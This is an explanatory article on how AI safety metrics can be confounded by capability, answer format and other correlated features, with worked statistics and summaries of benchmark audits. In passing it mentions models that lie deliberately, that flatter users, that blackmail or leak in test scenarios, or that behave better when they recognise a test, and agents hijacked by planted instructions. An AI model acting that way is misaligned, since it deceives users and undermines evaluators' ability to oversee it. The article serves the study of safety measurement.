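# Robustness of AI safety metrics to correlated features

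## What a safety metric measures and what changes along with it

A safety metric is a number that represents a property of an AI system relevant to the harm the system could do. Examples include the share of harmful requests that a chatbot refuses and the share of factual questions that it answers truthfully. Most safety metrics come from a benchmark, which is a set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers, researchers and regulators read a higher score as evidence that the system has more of the property, such as refusing more reliably or lying less.

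This reading can be wrong even when the scoring is correct. A newer model will often know more than its predecessor, write longer answers, follow formatting instructions more exactly and recognise more readily that it is being tested, and any of these differences can change its score. Robustness to correlated features is the extent to which a metric still tracks the property it is meant to measure when such features vary. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), which reviews 373 studies, treats benchmark scores, safety metrics and training reward signals as one measurement problem, because all of them can improve while the property they are meant to reflect remains uncertain.

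The *target property* of a safety metric is what the metric should measure, such as honesty. A *correlated feature* is anything that tends to change with the target property across models, prompts or training steps. A *nuisance feature* is a correlated feature that affects the score but is not part of the target property.

### An honesty score that rises with knowledge

Suppose a benchmark measures honesty, meaning not asserting what one believes to be false, by counting correct answers to 100 factual questions with four options each. An older model knows 60 of the answers. It answers 54 of these questions correctly and deliberately picks a false option on the other six, so it is honest on 90% of the questions whose answers it knows. It guesses at random on the remaining 40 and gets ten right, for a score of 64.

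Its successor can answer 80 of the questions and lies at the same rate. It gets 72 points on the questions it can answer and five from guessing, for a score of 77. That is 13 points higher than the older model's honesty score, even though the successor is no more honest. If the successor had been less honest and lied on 15% of the questions it could answer, it would still have scored 73, nine points above the older model. Here honesty is the target property, and knowledge is a nuisance feature if it tends to increase along with honesty from one model to the next.

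The numbers are invented, but the problem is familiar to people who study benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews 445 papers that introduce benchmarks for language models. It recommends that when a task requires world knowledge that the benchmark is not meant to measure, developers test that knowledge directly and adjust the score. In the example, this means counting only the questions whose answers each model knows, which gives 54 out of 60 and 72 out of 80, or 90% for both. The adjustment requires an independent way to find out what a model believes, which is the hard part of separating honesty from accuracy.

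### Why a good correlation can mislead

The usual way to defend a metric is to show that it correlates with some slower and more trusted measure of the same property. A small model shows how little this can establish. Write T for the target property, N for the nuisance feature and M for the score, and let

M = T + N.

Suppose that across some collection of AI models T and N have the same variance, σ², and correlate at r. The covariance of M with T is then σ²(1 + r), and the variance of M is 2σ²(1 + r). Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

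correlation of M with T = √((1 + r)/2).

The table below gives the result for three values of r. If T and N also follow a normal distribution, we can calculate how often M ranks a pair of models in the wrong order on T. The last column is for M = T + 2N, a score in which the nuisance feature counts double.

| r | Correlation of M with T | Pairs in which T and N disagree | Pairs that M orders wrongly | Correlation if N counts double |
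|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 20% | 10% | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.71 | 50% | 25% | 0.45 |
| −0.8 | 0.32 | 80% | 40% | −0.45 |

The middle columns explain the rest. When one model is higher on both T and N, M always ranks the pair correctly. When one is higher on T and the other on N, M does no better than chance, because the differences in T and N are equally variable and the larger one determines the ranking. A correlation of 0.95 therefore mostly reflects how rare these disagreements were in this collection of models, and doesn't show how M performs on them.

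Now suppose that researchers validate the honesty score on models of several sizes and generations, where knowledge and honesty have grown together at r = 0.8. They find a correlation of 0.95 and publish the metric. A developer then uses it to choose between versions of a single model that differ only in the last stage of training. Among these versions knowledge and honesty may have nothing to do with each other, and the correlation falls to 0.71. If the training recipes that add the most facts also make the model less candid, r turns negative and the metric is close to useless. With the double weight it is worse than useless, because it then tends to prefer the less honest version. Nobody has altered the metric in the meantime. (Someone who sets out to raise the score, and finds facts cheaper to add than honesty, will bring about this kind of separation on purpose.)

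The formula is also symmetrical, so M correlates equally with N and T. The 0.95 correlation would therefore support the claim that M measures knowledge as strongly as the claim that it measures honesty. Researchers who collect only M and T in a validation study cannot distinguish between these claims.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists had this problem with personality and intelligence tests, and AI researchers now use their vocabulary for it. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a test needs evidence of both *convergent validity*, meaning that its score agrees with other measures of the same property, and *discriminant validity*, meaning that its score does not merely repeat measures of a different property. A test can fail on discriminant validity alone if it correlates too highly with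 a test it should differ from.

Campbell and Fiske start from the observation that every test combines a trait with a method. A questionnaire about honesty measures honesty, but it also measures whatever questionnaires measure in general, such as a readiness to agree with any statement. Two tests that share a method can agree for that reason alone. In the notation above, suppose two scores are T₁ + N and T₂ + N, where T₁, T₂ and N are uncorrelated with one another and have equal variance. The scores will still correlate at 0.5. They therefore distinguish reliability, which is agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by very similar methods, from validity, which is agreement between attempts by very different methods. Getting the same number from two runs of the same safety benchmark is evidence of reliability only.

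The remedy they proposed is to measure several traits, each by several methods, and to set out all the correlations in one matrix. They then look for four things:

- Measures of the same trait by different methods should correlate well above zero. This is the convergent part.
- That correlation should be higher than the correlation between measures that share neither trait nor method.
- It should also be higher than the correlation between different traits that happen to share a method.
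- The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method one uses.

Most of the published tests that Campbell and Fiske examined failed these demanding requirements. One case, from data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, compared classmates' ratings of schoolchildren's honesty with a word-association test of honesty. The two measures correlated at 0.12. The honesty ratings correlated at 0.74 with the same classmates' ratings of courtesy, almost as high as the reliability of the honesty ratings (0.80). The children seem to have been rating something like their general good opinion of each classmate. The reliability of the ratings alone would not have revealed this problem.

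Another of Campbell and Fiske's cases is closer to the usual complaint about safety scores. R. L. Thorndike showed in 1936 that a test of social intelligence measured nothing separate from ordinary mental ability. In the part of his data that they reproduce, three subtests of social intelligence correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, and with subtests of a mental alertness test at 0.29 to 0.48.

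Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to AI in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 language models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks whose scores were saturated or sensitive to output format, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models. Benchmark developers do not set out to cover every combination of trait and method, so the researchers grouped each benchmark by the concept that its developers claim to measure. They then tested whether model rankings agree more within groups than across them.

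Safety metrics often measure other things besides the property they are meant to test. The clearest single case is BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that one cannot tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

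The scoring method mattered too. Some benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. Desai and colleagues grouped benchmarks by concept (reasoning, comprehension and refusal) and predicted how well pairs of them agreed. The coefficient was 0.53 for matching on whether they used an LLM judge and −0.06 for sharing a concept. When the formats were divided more finely, into three, the coefficients were 0.28 for a shared format and 0.14 for a shared concept. The exact split therefore depends on how the formats are coded, but format had the larger coefficient both times.

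Safety benchmarks with the same label frequently agreed only weakly, but they may still be good benchmarks. Desai and colleagues point out that a concept such as refusal or bias may have several legitimate parts, and two benchmarks that measure different parts well will not agree. A high correlation with something a benchmark is not meant to measure, as with BBQ, is stronger evidence of a flaw than weak agreement is.

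### Which features to remove

Whether a feature that varies with a score should be removed from it depends on how the feature is connected to the target property and to the score. There are four possibilities.

The feature may affect only the score. Skill at multiple-choice tests, for example, does not affect how a model responds when someone asks for help with a crime. The multiple-choice version of SGBench, a safety benchmark, should measure refusal, but in the analysis by Desai and colleagues its model rankings cluster with those of other multiple-choice benchmarks, not with those of refusal benchmarks that allow free-form answers. Removing the effect helps, and the cleanest way is to change the test's format.

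An irrelevant feature is harder to correct for when it shares a cause with the safety property being measured. Suppose a refusal benchmark contains harmful requests in innocent wording and also requires answers in a strict format that a script can read. A more capable model will recognize and refuse more of the disguised requests, which is a real gain. It will also make fewer formatting errors, which raises its score even though formatting has nothing to do with refusal. (Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks require a specific output format.) Letting models retry after a malformed answer, as Bean and colleagues suggest, helps remove the formatting effect. But adjusting the score for everything correlated with capability would also remove the real gain.

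In the small model above, if an analyst regresses M on N across the collection of models and keeps the residual, the result is T − rN, and its correlation with T is √(1 − r²). At r = 0.8 that correlation is 0.6, down from 0.95 for the raw score. The adjusted score no longer rewards knowledge, but it measures only how much more honest a model is than its knowledge would lead one to expect. That may be the right measure for testing whether the metric detects anything beyond capability, but it is the wrong one for deciding which model to deploy. The same loss occurs whenever the analyst regresses on a feature that correlates with the target, whatever the reason for the correlation. Subtracting only N's direct contribution would recover T exactly, but the analyst would need to know the size of that contribution, which a table of correlations does not supply.

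Other features carry the target property's effect on the score. A model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon writes three sentences where a compliant model writes three pages. If an LLM judge rates answers by how much usable detail they contain, the refusing model gets its good rating partly because its answer is short. An analyst who adjusts for length because it predicts the rating will remove much of what the metric got right. In the extreme case, where refusal affects the rating only through length, the partial correlation between refusal and rating (the association left after removing length's association with both) is zero, even though the metric was working well. In a benchmark whose judge simply rates long answers higher, however, length belongs in the same category as multiple-choice skill. The correlations could look much the same in both benchmarks, so the analyst has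 to find out what the judge responds to.

Finally, the feature may be part of the target property, so removing it would change what the metric measures. Factual knowledge contaminates a measure of honesty, but it is a large part of what a metric should capture when the question is whether a medical chatbot gives patients correct information. A version of that score that ignored knowledge would be dangerous to rely on. Campbell and Fiske made this point about psychological tests. They noted that whether something counts as trait or method depends on what the tester wants to study, so a habit of agreeing with every statement may be a nuisance in one study and the subject of another.

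People can reasonably disagree about whether a correlated feature is a nuisance. In the DecodingTrust-Fair benchmark, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from attributes such as age, education, race and gender, and the score compares its predictions across race and gender. Desai and colleagues found that this score varies with a model's knowledge. They suggest that a model which knows more about historical inequality may show larger gaps between groups and so look less fair. That knowledge is a nuisance feature if bias means hostility or error, but if bias means letting group membership influence a prediction about an individual, the benchmark should catch this use of it.

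Under the earlier definition, a nuisance feature can affect only the score, affect both the target property and the score, or be a means by which the target property affects the score, because none of these roles makes it part of the target property. Knowing that something is a nuisance feature is therefore not enough to decide whether to remove it.

### How often benchmark papers define their target

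All of this requires a definition of the target property. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers on language-model benchmarks, published from 2018 to 2024, and found that 78.2% define what they measure. But 47.8% of those definitions are contested, meaning that the term has many possible definitions or no clear one, so about 41% of the papers have a widely agreed definition. Alignment benchmarks often have contested targets, such as "harmlessness". Of all the papers, 53.4% offer evidence that the benchmark measures what it should, and 35.2% compare it with other benchmarks for something similar, which is the first step in checking convergent validity. Only 8.1% of the benchmarks concern alignment, so these figures describe language-model benchmarks in general better than they describe safety benchmarks.

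*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. It found that 79 (38%) tie their definitions or stand-in measures to an established framework, regulation or social standard, and that 72 (34%) state which risks they leave out. The review did not count definitions themselves, and Yu and colleagues caution that their counts come from manual coding and show tendencies rather than exact quantities. Even as rough figures, the counts mean that if an outsider finds a benchmark's score rising with knowledge or answer length, most benchmark papers will give little help in deciding whether that feature belongs in the score.

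## Checking whether a safety score follows general capability

In the invented honesty example, the newer model scored higher because it knew more. Anyone with scores for a few dozen models can check a real benchmark for the same effect by giving each model a single number for general ability and measuring how closely the safety score correlates with it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) applies this check to a wide range of safety benchmarks. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety progress.

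### How to compute a capability correlation

1. Put the scores of m models on b capability benchmarks into a matrix B, with one row for each model and one column for each benchmark.
2. Standardise every column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise a benchmark with widely spread scores would count for more than one with a narrow spread.
3. Find the first principal component, PC₁. This is the list of b weights, with squares that sum to 1, for which the weighted sum of a model's scores varies most from model to model. The capability score of model i is its weighted sum, (B · PC₁)ᵢ.
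4. Orient each safety score so that higher means safer. An attack success rate, for instance, becomes the share of attacks that fail.
5. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the safety scores. It compares the order of the models and ignores the size of the gaps between them.

Ren and colleagues ran this on 26 chat models and twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The capability scores ranged from −7.56 for Qwen-1.5 0.5B to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B. The first principal component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the benchmark scores.

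That percentage mostly restates how well the capability benchmarks agree. If b standardised benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first principal component weights them equally and accounts for a share

(1 + (b − 1)r) / b

of the variance. The capability benchmarks correlated at 0.675 on average, and with b = 12 the formula gives 0.70. So the figure doesn't show that there is a single faculty inside the models. It shows that a model which beats another on one of these tests usually beats it on the rest, and this is enough to make a one-number summary useful.

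The capability score also rises with training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Among 27 base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants, the two correlated at 0.965. Ren and colleagues therefore also correlated each safety benchmark with training compute, and usually got a similar result. This makes it less likely that their findings depend on which twelve benchmarks they chose to measure capability.

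### Results for the chat models of 2024

The table gives some of the correlations for chat models. They apply only to the models tested, which all date from 2024 or earlier (Llama 2 and 3, Qwen-1.5, Falcon, Mixtral and others).

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what everyday morality requires | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Choosing the true answer where many people hold a misconception | 0.81 |
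| MT-Bench | Holding a conversation that an LLM judge rates highly | 0.79 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Withstanding prompts that people wrote to get round refusal training | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Playing text adventures without seeking power or doing harm | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon | −0.88 |

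A correlation of 0.8 is high. Ren and colleagues compare it with the correlation of 0.815 between the SAT and ACT mathematics tests, which measure much the same thing. Their appendix provides a more informative comparison: ETHICS and TruthfulQA each correlate more strongly with the capability score than do four of the twelve benchmarks that make up that score (MATH, LAMBADA, GSM8K and BBH). These correlations alone therefore can't distinguish the two safety benchmarks from capability tests.

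A benchmark's label was a poor guide to its correlation with general capability. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI are both classed as "machine ethics", but their correlations have opposite signs. One possible reason is that ETHICS tests whether a model can identify what is right and MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves, although Ren and colleagues warn against trusting such distinctions without measuring. The correlation can also change when the same questions are scored differently. When models wrote free-text answers to TruthfulQA and a judge rated only their truth, the correlation was 0.33. It was 0.73 when the score also counted how often the answers were informative, so that "I have no comment" earned less. Two common formulas for calibration also give different correlations.

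In BBQ, the social bias test, the correlation with capability also depended on the type of question. It was 0.77 for questions whose context determines the answer and −0.37 for questions whose context is ambiguous. BBQ's creators included the clear-context questions as a question-answering comparison for the ambiguous ones, but according to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind reported scores on them as a safety metric.

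*Safetywashing* concludes that around half the safety benchmarks it examined follow capability closely enough for developers to pass off capability gains as safety progress. That count excludes benchmarks with a strongly negative correlation, since a developer can't advertise a score that falls as models improve. For discriminant validity, however, the size of the correlation matters regardless of its sign. A model can do well on WMDP by knowing little. That's acceptable for WMDP, because it is meant to measure dangerous knowledge, but a negative correlation of that size on a test of honesty or fairness would be as worrying as a positive one.

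### What a high correlation shows

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) announced the results on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter called shash42 objected that the method reflects how AI has progressed so far and reveals little about the benchmarks. Later models are more capable, and they have probably also had more safety training, because more safety research existed when they came out. Capability and safety scores would then correlate even if capability contributed nothing to safety. If developers began to apply unlearning, which is training that removes particular knowledge, to their strongest models, WMDP's correlation with capability would turn positive without any change to the benchmark. Someone who wanted a low correlation for their own benchmark could get one by including more models with heavy safety training.

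The co-author who posts as adamk accepted most of this, replying that a capability correlation isn't evidence of an intrinsic or causal link and that it depends on the choice of models and capability benchmarks. adamk described the correlation as a practical starting point for working out which safety problems will persist as models scale, and said it makes most sense when all the models come from the same class (the same mix of training techniques) or even the same family.

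Comparing base and chat models partly tests the objection. Base models have had no refusal training, so differences in refusal training can't explain a correlation among them. TruthfulQA scores still had a correlation of 0.70 with capability in base models, compared with 0.81 in chat models. For sycophancy, the correlations were −0.66 in base models and −0.67 in chat models. The objection can therefore explain only a small part of the result for these two benchmarks. The objection is much stronger for refusal and jailbreak tests, because their scores depend heavily on what each developer chose to train.

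Another objection is that safety gained through capability still counts, because users read fewer falsehoods when a stronger model repeats fewer of them. Ren and colleagues describe this as the assumption that capability is a rising tide that lifts all boats. They reply that risks also rise with capability, since the models that did better on TruthfulQA also had more of the knowledge that WMDP tests for. They also argue that safety research should aim at *differential progress*, meaning improvement in safety beyond what the ordinary growth of capability would bring. Safety researchers don't need to work on problems that scaling will solve, and developers should not claim credit for safety for merely training a larger model.

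Which side is right depends on how the score is used, as it did for the honesty score adjusted for knowledge. The raw score works for choosing a model to deploy, but a developer who claims that its safety work made a difference, or a researcher seeking funding to improve truthfulness, has to show more than a high raw score. The correlation doesn't show whether a benchmark such as TruthfulQA measures a property that really improves with capability or only measures capability itself. adamk and colleagues concede in a footnote that a benchmark may correlate highly with capability because it fails to capture the property it was built to measure.

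Another commenter, nostalgebraist, pointed out that a correlation doesn't show how much a safety score changes with capability. The slope of a regression line equals the correlation times the standard deviation of the safety score, divided by the standard deviation of the capability score. Two benchmarks might both correlate with capability at 0.8, while the standard deviation of scores across models is 15 points on the first and 1 point on the second. A model one standard deviation more capable than another will on average score 12 points higher on the first benchmark and 0.8 points higher on the second, so only the first is useful for advertising. adamk agreed that the variance of a benchmark's scores is worth reporting for this reason, and added that a low variance may have causes unrelated to quality.

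A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a safety benchmark is good either, as Ren and colleagues say. A benchmark that awarded points by coin toss would have an expected correlation of zero. They recommend that developers design new safety benchmarks to be less correlated with capability, and developers who do this need to show that the benchmark still measures something. The natural evidence is convergent validity, which means that the benchmark agrees with other tests of the same property, provided that capability doesn't explain the agreement.

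### Partial correlation

Suppose two refusal benchmarks, X and Y, correlate at 0.5 across a collection of models, and that X correlates with the capability score C at 0.7 and Y at 0.6. If X and Y had only capability in common, they would still correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the 0.5 correlation is weaker convergent evidence than it appears.

Partial correlation removes this part. The analyst regresses X on C and keeps the residuals, which are the differences between each model's actual score and the score that its capability predicts. The analyst then does the same for Y and correlates the two sets of residuals. The result is

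r(XY·C) = (r(XY) − r(XC) r(YC)) / √((1 − r(XC)²)(1 − r(YC)²)).

With these numbers, the numerator is 0.5 − 0.42 = 0.08 and the denominator is √(0.51 × 0.64) = 0.57, so the partial correlation is 0.14. Adjusting for capability removes nearly all of the apparent agreement. If the raw correlation had been 0.8, the same adjustment would have left 0.67, which would be good evidence of a shared target beyond capability.

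The remainder is also hard to estimate. With 26 independent models, the usual 95% interval around a partial correlation of 0.14 runs from about −0.27 to 0.51.

### The audit of agent-safety benchmarks

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, applied partial correlation to agents, models that act through tools such as email or a web browser. They wanted to know whether a developer choosing a model could substitute one agent-safety benchmark for another. They ran up to 22 models, released by nine developers in 2024 and 2025, on four benchmarks. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents at work and labels each one safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo plant hostile instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful multi-step task the agent completes. AgentDojo covered only five models, so most of the analysis uses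 the other three benchmarks.

They measured capability by averaging standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They converted everything to ranks before taking partial correlations, so that the results depend only on the order of the models.

Capability correlated at +0.60 with success on 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a test of ordinary agent work. After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues detected no correlation between any of the three safety scores and task success; the largest had a magnitude of 0.23. With about 20 models, however, the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was roughly 0.62 or larger. The result therefore doesn't establish that the safety benchmarks measure something other than competence, and Wang and colleagues rightly decline to call it discriminant validity.

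Wang and colleagues' clearest positive result is for AgentHarm. After adjusting for capability, they found that AgentHarm scores correlated at +0.72 across 19 models with a separate test that placed 50 forbidden requests inside three published jailbreak templates. Capability correlated with the jailbreak test at only +0.08, so the adjustment had little to remove. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so their agreement is evidence about that behaviour, not about safety in general. OpenAI models graded both tests, but when Wang and colleagues replaced the AgentHarm score with refusal rates judged by a Gemini model, the correlation fell only to +0.67.

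The correlation is less certain than it would be with 19 independent models, because models from the same developer share training data and methods. Wang and colleagues therefore repeatedly resampled the developers, keeping each one's models together, and recalculated the correlation each time. With only eight developers to draw from, the 95% interval runs from +0.17 to +0.97. This interval leaves out two models that could not complete AgentHarm's tool tasks. If both had scored a very safe 0.90, it would run from −0.22 to +0.90.

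The audit also found an apparent trade-off among seven models that disappeared when 18 were tested. The trade-off was between AgentHarm safety and R-Judge specificity, the share of harmless records that a model correctly calls harmless. The correlation was −0.64 with seven models and +0.02 with 18. The first result would have been easy to explain, since cautious models might both refuse more and raise more false alarms. But when Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation for all 18 is also unstable, since leaving out a single developer can move it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

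As with TruthfulQA, the correlation with capability depended on which R-Judge score was used. Specificity correlated with MMLU at +0.16, while balanced accuracy, which averages performance on the harmless and the unsafe records, correlated at +0.71. Both scores come from the same model answers, so it makes little sense to say that R-Judge does or doesn't follow capability without naming the score.

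Some of the audit's results bear on shash42's objection about training history. In a larger set of 41 models, Wang and colleagues correlated capability with safety separately for each of the six developers that had at least four models. The correlations varied in sign, averaging −0.14 for a test of whether models blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios and +0.26 for the jailbreak test. Models with similar capability scores differed in safety depending on the developer. This would be expected if refusal depends more on a developer's training choices than on capability, but six developers with a few models each are too small a sample to establish that.

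### Looking inside the benchmarks

A correlation between total scores can't show which questions are responsible for it. Several research groups in 2026 therefore worked from individual answers, with a method from educational testing called item response theory. In its common form, the probability that model i passes item j is

σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)),

where θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the item's difficulty, aⱼ is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Researchers can also give each model several abilities and test whether they predict the answers better than one does.

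*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, is one such method. Ai2 fitted it to the answers of 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks, without labelling the benchmarks as reasoning or safety. The fit produced two main abilities, which Ai2 called general reasoning and safety. Most of the jailbreak and harmful-request benchmarks correlated more strongly with safety. HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, had an absolute correlation of 0.90 with safety and 0.32 with reasoning. BBQ instead correlated with reasoning at 0.85, and its absolute correlation with safety was 0.06. WMDP correlated with reasoning at −0.89, almost the same as in the 2024 study.

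The second ability should have a narrower name than safety, because most of the ten safety benchmarks test the refusal of harmful requests. As Ai2 notes, the abilities that such an analysis finds depend on the benchmarks included. BBQ's near-zero result therefore means only that it has little to do with refusal. Its 0.85 with reasoning is more informative, and is consistent with the 0.77 for BBQ's clear-context questions in 2024 and with the comparison of BBQ and reasoning benchmarks by Desai and colleagues. Mistaking reasoning ability for a lack of bias matters because, according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

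Desai and colleagues also used individual answers to test whether pairs of benchmarks measure the same ability. For each pair, they fitted one statistical model with a single shared ability and another with a separate ability for each benchmark, then compared how well the two predicted held-back answers. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen passed item gets a higher predicted chance of being passed than a randomly chosen failed one. Separate abilities raised AUC by 0.012 on average for pairs of capability benchmarks and by the same amount for pairs of an ethics benchmark and a capability benchmark, so by this test ethics benchmarks are about as close to capability benchmarks as capability benchmarks are to one another. Refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) were clearly distinct, with a gain of 0.062. The study's main findings held when Desai and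 colleagues analysed AI models from before and after October 2024 separately, which is some evidence that the findings aren't peculiar to older models.

HarmBench does well in Ai2's analysis, but it measures more than one thing. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined it as part of HELM Safety, a public leaderboard that runs several safety benchmarks on the same models. Three of the four HELM datasets that might measure refusal could no longer separate the models, with average pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94. That left only HarmBench, at 0.67, with 81 models and 398 items. It has three types of item: direct harmful requests, requests inside a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A statistical model with a separate ability for each type predicted held-back answers better than the best single-ability model, with a log-loss (a penalty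 for poor predictions) of 0.258 against 0.322.

The copyright items differed most from the rest. Ability on direct requests correlated with ability on contextual requests at 0.79, but with ability on copyright requests at only 0.45. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a song lyric depends mostly on what it memorised in training, and much less on its readiness to refuse. Ai2 found independently that the copyright items lean towards general reasoning. Even without these items, two abilities predicted the answers slightly better than one, so copyright isn't the whole explanation.

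A score that mixes several behaviours can create apparent differences between companies. Stewart and colleagues matched OpenAI and Anthropic models on overall refusal ability and found 13 items on which matched models still differed by developer. When they matched models separately within each type of item, only one of these differences remained, probably because the overall score combines behaviours in which the developers have different strengths. But matching within a type can also remove real differences between developers, so the result doesn't rule them out.

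One number summarises safety benchmarks less well than it summarises capability benchmarks. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted a separate ability for each of eight safety benchmarks and analysed how these abilities vary together across 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variance. Three factors, which the paper calls refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (correlation 0.01). An over-refusal benchmark correlated negatively with the refusal benchmarks (−0.67 to −0.77), so a model can gain on some safety tests by getting worse on another.

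The factors could partly reflect how the benchmarks score answers, a problem Campbell and Fiske warned about, because grouping the benchmarks by content gives the same groups as grouping them by scoring method. The benchmarks in the refusal-strictness group all use language models as scorers, both benchmarks in the contextual-harm group look for set phrases in the answer, and the two in the truthfulness group use other kinds of trained scoring programs. A shared scorer can't explain why refusal and over-refusal run in opposite directions, but it might explain why Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of harmful requests, is grouped with TruthfulQA.

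### Choosing the models and the capability measure

The models in a capability check should resemble those that people will use the score to compare. If the models range from half a billion parameters to over a hundred billion, scores on almost any test that requires understanding the question will correlate strongly with capability, but that may be irrelevant to someone choosing between three leading models. Very weak models can also score as safer than capable ones because their answers make no sense. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 models of at most four billion parameters under a rule that gives 1 for a safe answer, 0 for a harmful one and 0.5 for anything ambiguous or irrelevant. Under this rule, a model that answers every request with gibberish scores 0.5, while a fluent model that refuses 40 of 100 harmful requests and fulfils the rest scores 0.4.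 Ambiguous scores were so common that the ranking of models changed substantially depending on how Shaik and colleagues treated them. On one benchmark, the two smallest versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, scored as safer than the larger versions.

Leaving out models that can't do the task avoids this, but the exclusions can also affect the result, as the two missing models in the AgentHarm analysis show. It's best to fix the list of models and the exclusion rules before looking at any correlations, which also addresses shash42's worry about choosing models to get a convenient number. If there are enough models, the analyst should report the correlation within developers or training classes as well as across all models.

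The capability measure should cover the abilities that the safety test demands. MMLU and GPQA test knowledge and reasoning, but an agent benchmark also requires planning and tool use. Wang and colleagues say that their adjusted results hold only for the part of capability that MMLU and GPQA capture. An average or first principal component of many benchmarks is broader, and adamk suspects that the choice between these two makes little difference. The measure should exclude benchmarks on which nearly every model gets full marks, because standardising their scores magnifies the remaining noise. The analyst also has to decide what counts as a capability benchmark. The 2024 study treats GPQA as a *safety* benchmark, since researchers use it to study how to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. It correlated with capability at 0.78, and both Wang and colleagues and Ai2 now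 use it to measure capability.

Controlling for a noisy capability score removes only part of capability's influence. In the worked example above, suppose the capability score has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 30% of its variance is noise. The two refusal benchmarks' correlations with capability then shrink from 0.7 and 0.6 to 0.59 and 0.50. The partial correlation between the benchmarks comes out at 0.29 instead of 0.14, so they appear to share about twice as much beyond capability as they do.

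Seven models are far too few to estimate the correlation reliably. By the usual approximation, a correlation of −0.64 from seven independent models has a 95% interval of about −0.94 to +0.22, which includes the +0.02 that appeared later. Estimating a correlation near zero to within ±0.2 takes nearly 100 independent models, and more if some come from the same developer, because their scores are not independent. Few benchmark developers can afford to run that many. Desai and colleagues have published the answers and scores of their 53 models on all 56 benchmarks, so the developer of a new safety benchmark can run it on some of those models and compare the results with the published scores.

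## Changing one feature while holding the target fixed

A researcher can test whether a nuisance feature affects a score by changing that feature in a test item, leaving the target property as it was, and scoring both versions. If the score changes by more than it does when the original item is rerun, the feature caused the change. A correlation across models can't show why two scores move together, because the models differ in many ways at once.

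Suppose that M = T + wN, where w is the nuisance feature's weight in the score. Two versions of an item with the same T and different N will differ in score by

M₂ − M₁ = w(N₂ − N₁).

Holding the target T fixed removes the effect of its correlation with the nuisance feature N, so the experiment measures N's direct contribution, which can't be determined from correlations alone. The experiment also needs only one model or judge rather than a large collection of models. A few hundred pairs of answers can show that one judge rewards apologies, though another judge may behave differently.

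Most of the work is making sure that nothing else changed. A longer answer usually contains more information, and reformatting a question may change its meaning. If the researcher only adds text, a program can confirm that the original text is intact. If the wording has to change, people need to check that the meaning is still the same. The researcher should also rescore some unchanged items, because LLM judges sometimes give the same item a different verdict even at temperature zero, which should remove randomness.

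### Separating tests from test formats

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. Researchers look for it because a model with this ability could behave better in tests than in ordinary use. They often use a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. They usually train the probe to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages, which it does almost perfectly. But many benchmark questions have four lettered options and few chat messages do, so a probe that had only learned to detect lettered options could be nearly as accurate.

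In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated these explanations with a factorial design that paired each context (test or deployment, meaning ordinary use) with each format (benchmark or casual).

Two of the four combinations were easy to find. Benchmark questions came from MMLU, GSM8K and ARC (a set of school science questions), and casual deployment prompts came from ShareGPT (a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT). For casual tests, Devbunova used the opening lines of dialogues in MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations. For deployment prompts in benchmark format, the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

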